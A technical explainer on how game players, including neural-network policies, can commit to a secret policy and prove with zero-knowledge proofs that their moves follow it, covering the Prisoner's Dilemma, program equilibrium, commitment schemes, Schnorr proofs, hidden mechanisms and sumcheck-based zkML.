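# Proving that a move came from a secret, committed policy

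## What does a player who wants to cooperate need to show?

A commit-and-prove scheme is a cryptographic protocol that lets a party fix a secret by publishing a short value computed from it and later prove statements about that secret without revealing it. In a game, the secret can be a player's policy, which is the rule that maps everything the player has observed so far (the history) to its next move. The policy may be three lines of code or a large neural network. Such proofs matter for an old problem in game theory, where two self-interested players would both gain from cooperating but neither has a reason to.

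The standard model of that problem is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players, Row and Column, each choose once between cooperating and defecting, and neither sees the other's choice before making its own. The payoffs, Row's first, are usually these:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
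| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So Row does better by defecting whatever Column does, and the same holds for Column. Both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Suppose that Row tells Column beforehand that it will cooperate. Column does best by defecting whether or not it believes Row, and if Row does cooperate, defecting gets Column 5 instead of 3. Column also has little reason to believe Row, because sending the message doesn't lower Row's payoff and a Row that means to defect has every motive to send it. A conditional promise ("I will cooperate if you do") is no better, since once Column has cooperated, Row gets 3 by keeping the promise and 5 by breaking it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* asks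 why either player should expect the other to carry out an intention if there is benefit in ignoring it.

A binding promise does not help either if it is unconditional. If Row proves that it will cooperate whatever Column does, Column defects and gets 5, leaving Row with 0. Row needs to show that it cooperates with a player that cooperates and defects against one that defects. Column then gets 3 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects.

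### Policies that read each other, and policies that only compare

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) makes this dependence exact. Each player submits a program to a machine that runs both, and each program can read the other's text. One such program compares the two texts, cooperates if they are the same and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. A player that submits anything else, even a copy with one character changed, gets at most 1, because the other program defects. Neither player can gain by deviating alone, so the pair is an equilibrium, reached in a single round.

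Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain mutual cooperation and any other feasible outcome that gives each player at least its threat point, which is the most it can get when the others try to minimize its payoff. In the game above, the threat point is 1 for each player, so two programs could hold the players to a deal in which Row always cooperates and Column cooperates half the time, for average payoffs of 1.5 and 4. Being able to read each other's policies makes such agreements possible but doesn't determine which one the players reach.

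Comparing texts is also brittle. Two programs that do this defect against each other if one is in C++ and the other in Python, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out. Later programs look at behaviour instead. The standard example in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) searches for a formal proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. Two copies of this program cooperate if the maximum is large enough. Another kind, described in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), simulates the opponent, with a small chance at each step of cooperating outright so that the nested simulations end. That design suits opponents whose code is hard to interpret, as is usual with neural networks,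 but it still needs the opponent's code to run the simulation.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld et al., 2023) requires players to show much less. Each player sees only a number measuring how different their two policies are. In the paper's worked example, a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5, and the other payoffs are as above. Each player submits a threshold and cooperates if the difference it observes is no larger than that threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. If both submit a threshold of 1, the gap is 0 and the observed difference can't exceed 1, so both always cooperate.

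If one player lowers its threshold by a small amount δ, the gap becomes δ, so that player defects with probability 2δ and its opponent with probability δ. In this version of the game, defecting raises a player's payoff by 1 whatever the opponent does, and the opponent's defection lowers it by 3. On average, the player who lowered its threshold gains 2δ and loses 3δ, so it ends up worse off.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a pair of thresholds at 1 is no longer an equilibrium. Defecting against a cooperator now gains 2, so a player who lowers their threshold slightly gains about 4δ and loses 3δ. The same noisy measure supports equal thresholds only up to two-thirds, where each player cooperates two times in three. How strong the evidence of similarity must be therefore depends on how much a lone defector can gain. A sharper measure restores full cooperation. Oesterheld and colleagues prove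 that every outcome that gives both players at least their threat points can be supported by some measure of difference, and that a measure with only two readings is enough.

Players may not find such equilibria even when they exist. When Oesterheld and colleagues had pairs of neural networks take turns learning the best response to each other in a more complex version of the dilemma, the networks generally settled into mutual defection. After pretraining that rewarded good play against copies of themselves and against random opponents, 26 of 28 pairs reached partial cooperation.

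The two approaches make different assumptions about access. Tennenholtz's programs receive the complete text of the other policy, and both players can rely on the machine to run the text it shows. In similarity-based cooperation, the players see almost nothing of each other, but someone must be able to compute the similarity score, and the players must be able to believe it. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest a mediator who wants to enable cooperation, or agents that can see that their policies came from the same code base. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) observes that this work takes the construction of a credible signal as given.

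Kundu and colleagues had large language models play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and gave each a score for how similar it was to its opponent. Six of the nine models moved from full defection at a score of 0% to full cooperation at 100%, while GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. In a further test, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that reflected only random noise. The samples were small, at ten per decision, but a player that cooperates because of an unfounded score is easy to cheat, since a rival only has to arrange for it to see a high one.

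### Why not publish the policy?

The obvious way to make the evidence checkable is to publish the policy. There are good reasons against it.

Anyone who has a copy of a policy can run it on invented histories before the real game, as often as they like, to search for one that makes it cooperate with a defector. A neural network that takes free-form messages as input probably has such a history, while a program that only compares texts does not. In games where a player must be unpredictable, revealing the policy hurts that player immediately. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) describes a game in which one player seals one of two choices in an envelope, the other player then picks, and the first wins by opening the envelope to reveal a different choice. An opponent who could simulate the first player's policy exactly, including its random numbers, would match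 the sealed choice every time.

A policy can also reveal the information used to create it. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2026) considers a seller who posts the most profitable price. A buyer who knows the seller's beliefs about demand can usually work out the seller's costs from that price, and those costs may be a trade secret. If the policy is a neural network, its weights, the numbers produced by training, are also valuable because training is expensive. A player that publishes its weights to win cooperation in one game lets its rivals use the network everywhere else without paying to train it.

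However, secrecy can limit cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments of Duclaux and colleagues, the more the programs could learn about each other, the more cooperation an equilibrium could sustain.

A trusted go-between would resolve the conflict, if the players could find one. Canetti and colleagues retell the story of Goethe, who wanted to discover what his publisher would pay for a poem. He left a secret reserve price with his lawyer and invited the publisher to bid. The lawyer leaked the price, so the publisher could bid exactly that amount. A player with no go-between needs evidence that its opponent can check unaided without learning the policy.

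### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptography has a tool for each half of this. A commitment does the work of Goethe's envelope without the lawyer. The simplest kind uses a hash function, such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a value of 256 bits in such a way that the smallest change to the file gives an unrelated value. To commit to a policy π, the player draws a long random string r, the salt, and publishes

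c = H(r ‖ π),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means that the two strings are joined. To open the commitment it reveals r and π, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare.

The scheme has to be binding, meaning that the player cannot switch to another policy after publishing c. To switch, it would need a different policy and salt with the same hash. Such pairs exist, since there are more files than hash values, but nobody knows a feasible way to find one. The scheme also has to be hiding, meaning that c reveals nothing useful about π. Without the salt, a rival that suspected one of a thousand known policies could hash each of them and look for a match. A secret salt of 256 random bits prevents this, because the rival would have to try up to 2^256 salts for each policy.

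Halpern and colleagues define a commitment scheme for a single bit as hiding if no efficient algorithm can tell commitments to 0 from commitments to 1 with more than a negligible advantage. An advantage is negligible if, as the security parameter k grows, it eventually falls below 1/k^n for every fixed n. Their binding condition is stricter than the one a hash provides, because in their scheme no second valid opening exists.

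Opening a commitment reveals the secret. A zero-knowledge proof lets the player (the prover) convince another party (the verifier) that a statement about the secret is true without opening the commitment. To see how this is possible, suppose the prover has two balls that are identical except that one is red and the other green, and the verifier is colour-blind and doubts that they differ. The verifier puts the balls behind its back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the prover whether they were swapped. The verifier then repeats the test.

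- Completeness: if the statement is true, an honest prover convinces the verifier. When the balls do differ in colour, the prover answers correctly every time.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, the verifier accepts only with negligible probability. When the balls are the same colour the prover can only guess, and twenty correct guesses in a row have a chance of less than one in a million.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true. It hears only answers that it already knew, having done the swapping itself, and it never finds out which ball is red.

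For a policy, the statement might be that the prover knows a salt r and a policy π that hash to the published c, and that π gives the move m on the history h. This proof is much more complex than the one with two balls, but it has the same three guarantees.

The usual alternative to a zero-knowledge proof is trusted hardware, a processor that signs a statement about the code it is running. A verifier that accepts the signature must trust the chip and its maker, whereas the proof relies on assumptions about which computations are infeasible.

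### Three claims

A player that holds these tools may seem to have what it needs in order to cooperate. Whether it has depends on which of the following claims it can support:

1. This move is what the committed policy gives on this history.
2. The committed policy has a certain property, for instance that it never defects first.
3. The other player therefore has reason to cooperate.

A move proof shows that a move followed from the committed policy, whatever that policy is. Row can commit to "always defect", defect, and attach a valid proof that it followed its policy. In a one-shot game, the proof also can't influence Column's choice, because it arrives with Row's move, after Column has chosen. It may still be useful if the players meet again or if a third party punishes cheating.

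The player needs a property proof to support a claim about how the policy would behave on histories that have not occurred. Canetti and colleagues construct both kinds of proof for mechanisms, which are the rules of an auction, a sale or a contract. The designer of the mechanism commits to hidden rules, proves at the outset that they have a desired property (for example, that bidders do best by bidding honestly), and later proves that the outcome followed from the rules. An earlier version of their paper extended the method to players that commit to hidden strategies in sequential games and prove only certain properties of them. The guarantees assume that no party has exceedingly great computing power, and they have a small probability of error.

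A valid proof about Row's policy does not by itself give Column a reason to cooperate, because that depends on Column's incentives. If Row gives a sound property proof that it always cooperates, Column has reason to defect. If Row instead proves that it cooperates only with a player whose committed policy provably cooperates in return, Column can get 3 by committing to such a policy and 1 by defecting. This assumes that Column can produce the matching proof and that both players' moves come from the policies they committed to.

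## How can a move be tied to a policy that stays secret?

Row can tie its moves to a secret policy by publishing one value before the game and attaching a proof to each move. Write W for the policy, r for the salt, h for the history and a for the move, and let Com be the commitment function, for instance the salted hash. The protocol has five steps:

1. Row chooses W, draws r at random and registers C = Com(W; r).
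2. Play reaches some history h.
3. Row computes a = W(h) and plays a.
4. Row sends a proof that it knows a policy W and a salt r such that C = Com(W; r) and a = W(h).
5. Column runs a checking program on C, h, a and the proof, and accepts or rejects.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat in every round, always with the same C.

| Step | What becomes public | What only Row knows |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | C | W and r |
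| History | h | W and r |
| Move | a | W, r and every intermediate result in computing W(h) |
| Proof | the proof | the same, and the random numbers used to make the proof |
| Check | whether the proof is valid | the same |

Column must take the history h from its own record of the game, because otherwise Row could name a history on which its policy gives the move it wants to play. When both players move at once, Row also must not reveal its move a before Column has chosen. Each player can first commit to its move with an ordinary salted hash, then open the commitment once both have committed. The proofs can come later, which helps if they take long to compute.

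Row must register C before it sees h. Otherwise, it could choose its move first and then a policy to match, because for every history and every move, some policy gives that move. For example, "always defect" gives defection after every history.

Row must also register only once. With one commitment to "always cooperate" and another to "always defect", it could prove either move by choosing which commitment to cite. Two players can prevent this if each keeps the single value the other sent before the first round. If outsiders are supposed to punish cheating, they need a public register that shows the order of events.

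The protocol doesn't stop Row from playing something other than W(h) and sending no proof, so Column has to treat a missing proof as a failed one.

### Thirty-two policies

Memory-one policies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma are a small example. After the first round, each move depends only on the outcome of the previous round. Five bits describe such a policy, one for the first move and one for the response to each of the four possible outcomes, so there are 2^5 = 32 policies. In the table, 1 means "cooperate", 0 means "defect", and each pair of letters gives the player's own last move and then its opponent's.

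| Policy | First move | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Tit-for-tat cooperates at first and then copies whatever its opponent did last, which makes it the string 11010.

If Row publishes the hash of 11010 without a salt, Column can hash all 32 five-bit strings and find the match in far less than a second. A large neural network is no safer if Row downloaded it from a public site and left it unchanged, since Column can download and hash it too.

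With a random 256-bit salt, Column would have to try up to 32 × 2^256 = 2^261 combinations of policy and salt. Even trying them all wouldn't identify the policy. The hash has 2^256 possible values, so on average each policy has one salt that produces C. If the hash behaves like a random function, about 20 of the 32 policies have at least one such salt.

This is why Row proves in step 4 that it *knows* a suitable policy and salt, not just that they exist. On any given history, half of the 32 policies cooperate and half defect. A matching salt almost certainly exists for some policy in each half, so the claim that a suitable pair exists would be true whichever move Row made. But Row knows only the pair it started from, and finding another is infeasible.

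Cryptographers say that a prover knows a secret if someone able to rewind the prover and question it again from the same point could compute the secret from its answers.

### One move of tit-for-tat

A proof about a hash function is too long to follow by hand. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski describe a simpler commitment for single bits. It uses a large prime p for which q = 2p + 1 is also prime. Two public numbers, g₀ and g₁, are drawn at random from the squares modulo q, excluding 1. To commit to a bit b, the player draws a random exponent ρ and publishes g_b^ρ modulo q (the remainder after division by q).

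Take p = 11, q = 23, g₀ = 2 and g₁ = 3, which are far too small to be secure. Row commits to tit-for-tat, 11010, with the exponents 4, 9, 5, 2 and 7. Modulo 23,

3^4 = 12, 3^9 = 18, 2^5 = 9, 3^2 = 9, 2^7 = 13,

so Row publishes 12, 18, 9, 9, 13. The 9 in third place hides a 0 and the 9 in fourth place hides a 1. Every square modulo 23 except 1 is both a power of 2 and a power of 3, so the published numbers carry no information about the bits, however much computing power Column has.

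Binding depends on Row not knowing both exponents for the same number. If it knew both, it could work out the discrete logarithm ℓ for which g₁ = g₀^ℓ. With q = 23, anyone can find that 3 = 2^8 and open the 9 either way. When q has many hundreds of digits, nobody knows a feasible method on an ordinary computer, though a large quantum computer should be able to do it. Row must also not control the choice of g₀ and g₁, or it could pick ℓ first and set g₁ to g₀^ℓ. The players can take both numbers from a public source of randomness or generate them jointly.

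Suppose that in the last round Row cooperated and Column defected. Tit-for-tat now defects, and Row has to show that its third number, 9, hides a 0. In other words, it has to show that it knows an exponent ρ with 2^ρ = 9. A standard protocol, due to Claus Schnorr, does this without revealing ρ, which is 5:

1. Row draws a random number k, say 7, and sends t = 2^7 = 13.
2. Column draws a random challenge β, say 4.
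3. Row sends z = k + βρ = 7 + 4 × 5 = 27, which is 5 modulo 11.
4. Column checks that 2^z = t × 9^β. The left side is 2^5 = 9, and the right side is 13 × 9^4 = 13 × 6 = 78, which is also 9 modulo 23.

If Row could answer two different challenges after sending the same t, it could compute ρ from the difference between the answers. So if Row doesn't know ρ, it can prepare for at most one challenge. The chance of getting that challenge is 1 in 11 here and 1 in p in general.

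Column learns nothing about ρ, because it could have written the whole exchange by itself. It would pick β and z first and then calculate the t that makes the check succeed.

In practice, Row often generates the challenge by hashing its earlier messages, a technique called the Fiat–Shamir transform. Row can't predict the hash before it chooses t, so the challenge is random enough for the purpose. The proof is then a single message that anyone can check at any time.

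For this policy, Row could also have just revealed the exponent 5. Its defection had already shown the third bit, and the other four would have stayed hidden. This works only if the policy is a list with a separate entry for each history, and such lists quickly grow too long. A policy that looks back ten rounds needs about 1.4 million entries.

Suppose instead that Row cooperates until Column has defected more than s times, where s is a secret number from 0 to 7. Column has defected three times and Row still cooperates. Row has to prove that s is at least 3 without revealing anything else about s. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski solve this problem for a seller with a secret price, and their method works here too. A three-bit number is at least 3 exactly when either its first or second bit is 1, and either its first or third bit is 1. If s is 5, which is 101 in binary, both conditions hold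 because the first bit is 1. Row therefore has to prove two either-or statements about the committed bits of s.

Row proves an either-or statement by forging half of the proof, using the same trick that would have let Column write the exchange alone. Column sends one challenge, which Row may split into two parts that add up to it, one for each bit. Row chooses one part in advance, which makes it possible to forge that half. Column's challenge then determines the other part, so Row needs a genuine exponent for that half. Column can't tell which half Row forged.

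The method extends to any computation. The prover commits to every intermediate bit and proves that each follows correctly from earlier ones. When adding two secret numbers, for example, the prover also commits to the carries. Each place in the sum then has four bits to check: the two digits, the carry coming in and the carry going out. For a given digit of the result, only four of the sixteen possible combinations are valid, and the prover shows that the bits form one of these four without revealing which. A neural network is a long chain of additions, multiplications and comparisons, so the same approach covers it in principle, but proving every bit this way would be far too slow.

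### From commit-and-prove to LegoSNARK

Combining commitments and proofs carelessly can allow attacks. For instance, Row might register a copy of Column's commitment without knowing what is in it, then pass off Column's proofs as its own. *Universally Composable Two-Party and Multi-Party Secure Computation* (Canetti, Lindell and colleagues, 2002) defines the combination in a way that excludes such attacks.

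The commit-and-prove definition from Canetti, Lindell and colleagues starts from an imaginary go-between who can't be corrupted. A party deposits secret values with the go-between, and can add more over time. It can then ask the go-between to confirm a statement about everything it has deposited so far, which the go-between does only if the statement is true. A real protocol counts as secure if an attacker can achieve no more against it than against the go-between. They proved that protocols can meet this standard even when the attacker takes over any number of participants during the protocol, and regardless of what else is happening on the same network. Their protocols need a string of public reference bits and standard assumptions about which problems are infeasible to solve.

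In the 2002 definition, each commitment and each proof could take several messages back and forth. Later researchers turned to SNARKs (succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge), which are proofs sent in one short message and quick to check. They are called arguments because soundness holds only against provers with limited computing power. In *CC*, Kosba, Zhao and colleagues (2015) built a system that strengthens existing SNARKs so that developers can safely use them inside larger protocols, for statements they choose.

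According to Lipmaa's *Prover-Efficient Commit-And-Prove Zero-Knowledge SNARKs*, earlier schemes for useful kinds of statement either were slow for the prover or used a commitment that depended on the kind of statement to be proved. A player can't register the second sort of commitment as C, because it has to register C before it knows everything it will want to prove. Lipmaa proposed a commitment that doesn't depend on the statement and used it to build efficient proofs of several kinds.

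*LegoSNARK* (Campanelli, Fiore and Querol, 2019) uses this separation to build proof systems. It divides a computation into parts, proves each part with a small specialised SNARK, and links the proofs through commitments to the values that the parts share. A method that is fast for arithmetic can then handle that part of the computation, and one suited to logical operations can handle the rest. The IMDEA Software Institute's *Dario Fiore, Anaïs Querol and Matteo Campanelli have developed LegoSNARK* (2019) gives the example of a tenant who wants to convince a landlord that her income exceeds the rent without revealing the income.

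A move proof divides naturally into two parts. One shows that the policy used is the one committed to in C, and the other shows that this policy gives the move a on h. Each part can use whatever method suits it, but linking them efficiently is a separate problem when the policy is a large network.

### Goethe without the lawyer

Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski's paper on mechanisms is the most complete treatment of hidden rules that bind the party who chose them. Under Goethe's arrangement with his publisher, if the publisher bid at least the secret reserve price, he would get the poem and pay the reserve price, not his bid. Bidding lower could only lose him the poem, so he had reason to bid what it was worth to him, which was what Goethe wanted to find out. Benny Moldovanu and Manfred Tietzel described the problem with the secrecy in their 1998 study of the episode: "if it is secret, what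 is to stop the seller from reneging?" Goethe used the lawyer to solve this problem.

Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski replace the trusted mediator with three messages. First, the designer sends a commitment to the rules and a proof that they have the promised properties. The participants then report their private information, such as what an item is worth to them. Finally, the designer announces the outcome and proves that it follows from the committed rules.

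With this protocol, Goethe would have committed to the bits of his price. If the publisher had bid at least that price, Goethe would have opened the commitment, and the sale would have gone ahead at his price. Otherwise, he would have proved that his price was above the bid without revealing anything else about it.

The promised properties are usually individual rationality and incentive compatibility. A mechanism is individually rational if no one who reports honestly can expect to lose by taking part, and incentive compatible if honest reporting is each participant's best choice whatever the others report. A single secret price always has both properties, but other rules may not.

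In one of the paper's examples, a seller charges s₁ for the first half of the chance to win an item and s₂ for the second half. A buyer who reports a value v gets each half for which v/2 is at least the price, except that he can't have the second without the first. Suppose s₁ is 6 and s₂ is 2. An honest buyer with a value of 10 gets nothing, because 5 is less than 6. If he claims a value of 12, he gets the item for 8 and gains 2. The mechanism is incentive compatible, meaning that honesty is the buyer's best choice, exactly when s₁ is no greater than s₂. The seller can therefore prove incentive compatibility by proving this inequality between the two committed prices, without revealing either one to the buyer.

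Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski set four requirements for mechanisms in general. Two numbers measure the strength of the protection. B is the computing power of the strongest attacker it should withstand, and ε is the largest acceptable chance that an attack succeeds.

- Implementing: if the designer follows the instructions, every check passes and the outcome is the one that the rules give. This holds with certainty.
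- Committing: whatever a designer with computing power up to B does, its first message settles on some set of rules that has the promised properties. The chance that both checks pass and the outcome differs from what those rules give is at most ε.
- Hiding: take any two mechanisms that have the promised properties. After the first message, no program with computing power up to B can tell them apart by more than ε, meaning that its chance of naming the first one differs by at most ε between the two cases. After the outcome, the same is true of any two mechanisms that would have given that outcome.
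- Computationally unobtrusive: the honest parties do hardly more work than they would if the designer published the rules. Their work grows almost in proportion to the length of the rules and of the proof of their properties at the first message, and to the running time of the rules at the last. It also grows more slowly than any power of B or 1/ε, even the millionth root.

The committing requirement holds even for a designer that has no rules in mind. Its program may produce messages by some obscure method, but if the messages pass the checks, then except with probability ε there are rules that the outcome obeys.

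The main theorem is that protocols meeting all four requirements exist for any limits on the length and running time of the rules, and for any B and ε. The theorem holds if any one of four computational assumptions is true. The first is that nobody can feasibly undo RSA encryption without the key. The second, learning with errors, is that nobody can feasibly solve certain large systems of linear equations that contain small random errors. The third is that a variant of the discrete-logarithm problem and a simpler version of learning with errors are both hard. The fourth is that a further variant of the discrete-logarithm problem, for groups with additional structure, is hard. Cryptographers generally expect only learning with errors to survive quantum computers. The proof turns any program that breaks the protocol into one that solves the underlying problem.

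Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski describe the particular cryptographic components behind the theorem as a proof of concept. Their small pricing examples can run on a smartwatch, but the theorem gives no running time for a large set of rules.

### Rules that toss coins

When a rule uses chance, the designer has to prove that the coin tosses were fair. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski treat a randomized mechanism as an ordinary function with one more input, a string of random bits. In the general protocol, these bits become public after the participants have reported.

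Another of their examples hides even the random bits. The seller wants to charge an expected price without revealing it. For example, instead of paying $17, the buyer pays $1,000 with probability 17/1,000 and otherwise nothing. The seller draws a secret random number and makes a pair of commitments for each bit, one to the bit and one to its opposite. The buyer then sends his own random number, and each of its bits determines whether the two commitments in one pair swap places. The first commitments in the pairs now encode a new number that only the seller knows, and it is uniformly random as long as either party chose at random. The seller proves whether this number is below the hidden threshold that corresponds to the price, and the buyer learns only what he has to pay.

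A player with a randomized policy needs the same device. For example, Row might commit to a more forgiving tit-for-tat that cooperates one time in three after Column defects. If Row tossed its own coins unobserved, it could defect every time and blame bad luck. Public random bits would remove that excuse, but Column could predict Row's move if it had guessed the policy and saw the bits before choosing its own move. The hidden draw prevents Row from choosing the result and Column from seeing it. Row still learns the result before it moves and might stop if it dislikes it, which is another reason to count a missing proof as a violation.

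### From a designer to a player

The cryptography for mechanisms works almost unchanged for policies, because a policy maps a history to a move just as a mechanism maps reports to an outcome. The four requirements describe a mechanism that runs once, while a policy may make thousands of moves, but the underlying scheme allows any number of proofs about one commitment. Each further move can still reveal more about the policy to an observer.

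The game theory also carries over, with some care. Commitments are secure only against players with limited computing power, whereas standard game theory assumes no such limits. Halpern and colleagues point out that when players are programs with limited power, a best strategy may not exist, because a program that spends slightly longer trying to break the commitment does slightly better. They therefore count a set of strategies as an equilibrium if no efficient program can gain more than a negligible amount by deviating. They prove that if a game with commitments properly represents a game with sealed envelopes, every equilibrium of the envelope game has a counterpart in the commitment game. One can thus analyse the players' incentives as if commitments were perfect and deal with the cryptography separately.

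Someone with unlimited computing power could read the secret in the scheme that Halpern and colleagues use, but could not change it. If the commitment is instead built from powers of g₀ and g₁, that person could change the secret but not read it. This second kind suits a player whose policy will still be valuable in twenty years. If someone then finds a fast way to compute discrete logarithms, the old commitments will still reveal nothing, and being able to change the secret won't matter because the games will be over.

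Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski remark that economists largely agree on what properties a mechanism should have, whereas in many possible applications of zero-knowledge proofs it is unclear precisely what one would want to prove. There is no agreed list of properties for policies. "Is willing to cooperate" is too imprecise to prove as it stands, and an exact version has to mention the opponent's policy, which may also be secret.

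Once the publisher knows that the mechanism is incentive compatible, he can decide what to bid without knowing anything else about the rules, because honest bidding is best for him whatever the price is. Few properties of a policy let an opponent choose a move this way. Suppose Row proves that it cooperates in the first round and continues to cooperate as long as both players do. Both tit-for-tat and "always cooperate" fit that description. Column does best against "always cooperate" by defecting in every round, but against tit-for-tat in a long game it does better to cooperate, at least until near the end. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski exclude from their framework a similar case, in which someone has to choose between the hidden mechanisms of several competing designers. He can't choose between them just by knowing that each is individually rational and incentive compatible.

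## How is a neural network's computation proved?

To prove a network's move, Row writes its whole calculation as equations between whole numbers and proves that it knows secret weights that satisfy them. Proofs about machine-learning computations, known as zkML, mostly use equations over a finite field. The simplest kind of finite field consists of the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime and every sum and product is reduced modulo p. The number p − 1 serves as −1. Arithmetic in a field is exact, so there are no rounding errors. Two different polynomials of degree d take the same value at no more than d points of the field. If Column picks a point at random from a very large field and two polynomials agree there, they are almost certainly the same polynomial. Most of the checks below depend on this fact.

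A single-layer network is enough to follow the steps. In each round, it takes two numbers that describe the history and outputs one score for defection and one for cooperation. Row will prove the scores for two rounds at once.

### Rounding the network to integers

Suppose that training produced these weights:

| | Defect | Cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| First input | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Second input | 0.24 | 0.77 |

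Row multiplies each weight by 4 and rounds, which gives 1, 2, 1 and 3. The inputs are 1 and 2 in the first round and 3 and 3 in the second. With semicolons between the rows of each matrix, the calculation is

X = [1 2; 3 3], W = [1 2; 1 3], Y = XW = [3 8; 6 15].

Every entry of Y is about four times too large, so the network divides by 4 and rounds again. The final scores are 1 and 2 in the first round and 2 and 4 in the second. The original weights would have given 0.75 and 2.03 in the first round and 1.53 and 3.78 in the second. The integer model is a slightly different policy from the original network, so Row has to commit to the integer model and play its moves.

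*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system for proving that a committed integer language model with about 30 billion weights produced a given text from a given prompt. The model's weights are whole numbers from −127 to 127. The weights that feed one output share a scale, which is a power of two, so the network can add up thousands of products exactly and round only once, at the end.

### Checking a matrix product with sumcheck

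Column doesn't know the weights W, so it can't check Y = XW by multiplying the matrices. The 1992 sumcheck protocol replaces the multiplication with a check that needs only one number computed from W.

Row and Column first turn each matrix into a polynomial. For Y, it is

Y(u, v) = 3(1−u)(1−v) + 8(1−u)v + 6u(1−v) + 15uv.

When u and v are 0 or 1, the formula gives back the four entries of the matrix, with u selecting the row and v the column. But it also has a value at every other pair of field elements. It is called the multilinear extension of the matrix. With the same construction for X and W, the rule for multiplying matrices becomes

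Y(u, v) = X(u, 0)·W(0, v) + X(u, 1)·W(1, v).

Both sides are polynomials, so Column can test whether they are equal by evaluating both at a random point. Take p = 101, and suppose Row has already told Column what Y is.

1. Column picks u = 2 and v = 2 at random and computes Y(2, 2) = 3 − 16 − 12 + 60 = 35.
2. Row sends the polynomial g(T) = X(2, T)·W(T, 2). Here X(2, T) = 5 − T and W(T, 2) = 3 + 2T, so g(T) = 15 + 7T − 2T².
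3. Column checks that g(0) + g(1) = 15 + 20 = 35.
4. Column picks T = 4 at random and computes g(4) = 15 + 28 − 32 = 11.
5. Column computes X(2, 4) = 1 from the history. Row then has to prove that its committed weights give W(4, 2) = 11, since 1 × 11 = 11.

Now suppose Row wants to defect in the second round, although its policy scores cooperation higher. It reports 19 instead of 6 in Y, which raises defection's score from 2 to 5. Column then finds Y(2, 2) = 9, so Row needs a polynomial with g(0) + g(1) = 9. It might send 15 − 19T − 2T². At T = 4 this is −93, or 8 modulo 101. Column rejects because X(2, 4)·W(4, 2) is still 11.

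Row could have been lucky in two ways. The false Y and the true one might have agreed at Column's choice of u and v, and the chance of that is at most 2 in 101. Or the false g might have agreed with the true one at Column's choice of T. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points, so the chance of that is also at most 2 in 101.

Larger matrices give a sum with more terms, and each round of the protocol halves the number of terms. Solberg's general bound on the probability that a false claim is accepted is nd/|F|, where n is the number of variables in the sum, each taking the values 0 and 1, d is the polynomial's maximum degree in each variable, and |F| is the number of elements in the field. For example, the language model Qwen2.5-32B has layers with 5,120 inputs. Thirteen rounds are enough for a sum of that length, because 2^13 is 8,192, and with d = 2 the error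 is at most 26/|F|.

Sable uses the prime p = 2^31 − 2^24 + 1, about 2.1 billion, because numbers of that size fit into one machine word. An error probability of 26/p, about one in 80 million, would be too high when a prover can keep trying. Column's random choices therefore come from a larger field built on top of the integers mod p, with about 2^124 elements.

Multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix the usual way takes mkn multiplications. The sumcheck protocol uses the structure of the matrix product, so once the product is known, the prover needs only on the order of mk + kn operations. For one large layer of Qwen2.5-32B and a text of 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words), that is roughly 160 million operations for the proof, compared with 580 billion for the multiplication. Most of the work of proving comes from steps other than this one.

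In a deeper network, X is the output of the previous layer, and Column can't compute X(2, 4) by itself. Row proves this value with another sumcheck, which ends in a claim about the layer before. The proof continues back through the layers until it reaches the history, which Column knows. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) says that many zkML systems use sumcheck because it suits layered computations.

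The protocol described above isn't zero-knowledge, because Column learns something about the weights from g and W(4, 2). Some systems hide these values with random masks, but Sable doesn't, so Solberg recommends it only for models whose weights are already public.

### Lookup tables for rounding and softmax

Sumcheck handles additions and multiplications. A network also rounds, compares and takes exponentials, which are not low-degree polynomials. Row can prove these steps with a lookup argument, in which the players agree on a public table of permitted values and Row proves that every value it used is in the table. Proving each step bit by bit would be far too slow.

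For example, the network divides Y by 4 and rounds the result to a whole number c. The rounding is correct exactly when the remainder Y + 2 − 4c is 0, 1, 2 or 3. For Y = 15 and c = 4, the remainder is 1. Row proves the rounding by looking up the remainder in a table of those four values.

Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, needs a larger table. Softmax divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Subtracting the highest score from every score doesn't change the result and leaves no score above 0, so the table only has to cover e^(−x) for x of 0 or more. Multiplied by 10 and rounded, the values are 10, 4 and 1 for x = 0, 1 and 2, and 0 from x = 3 on. In this example, the table runs up to x = 30.

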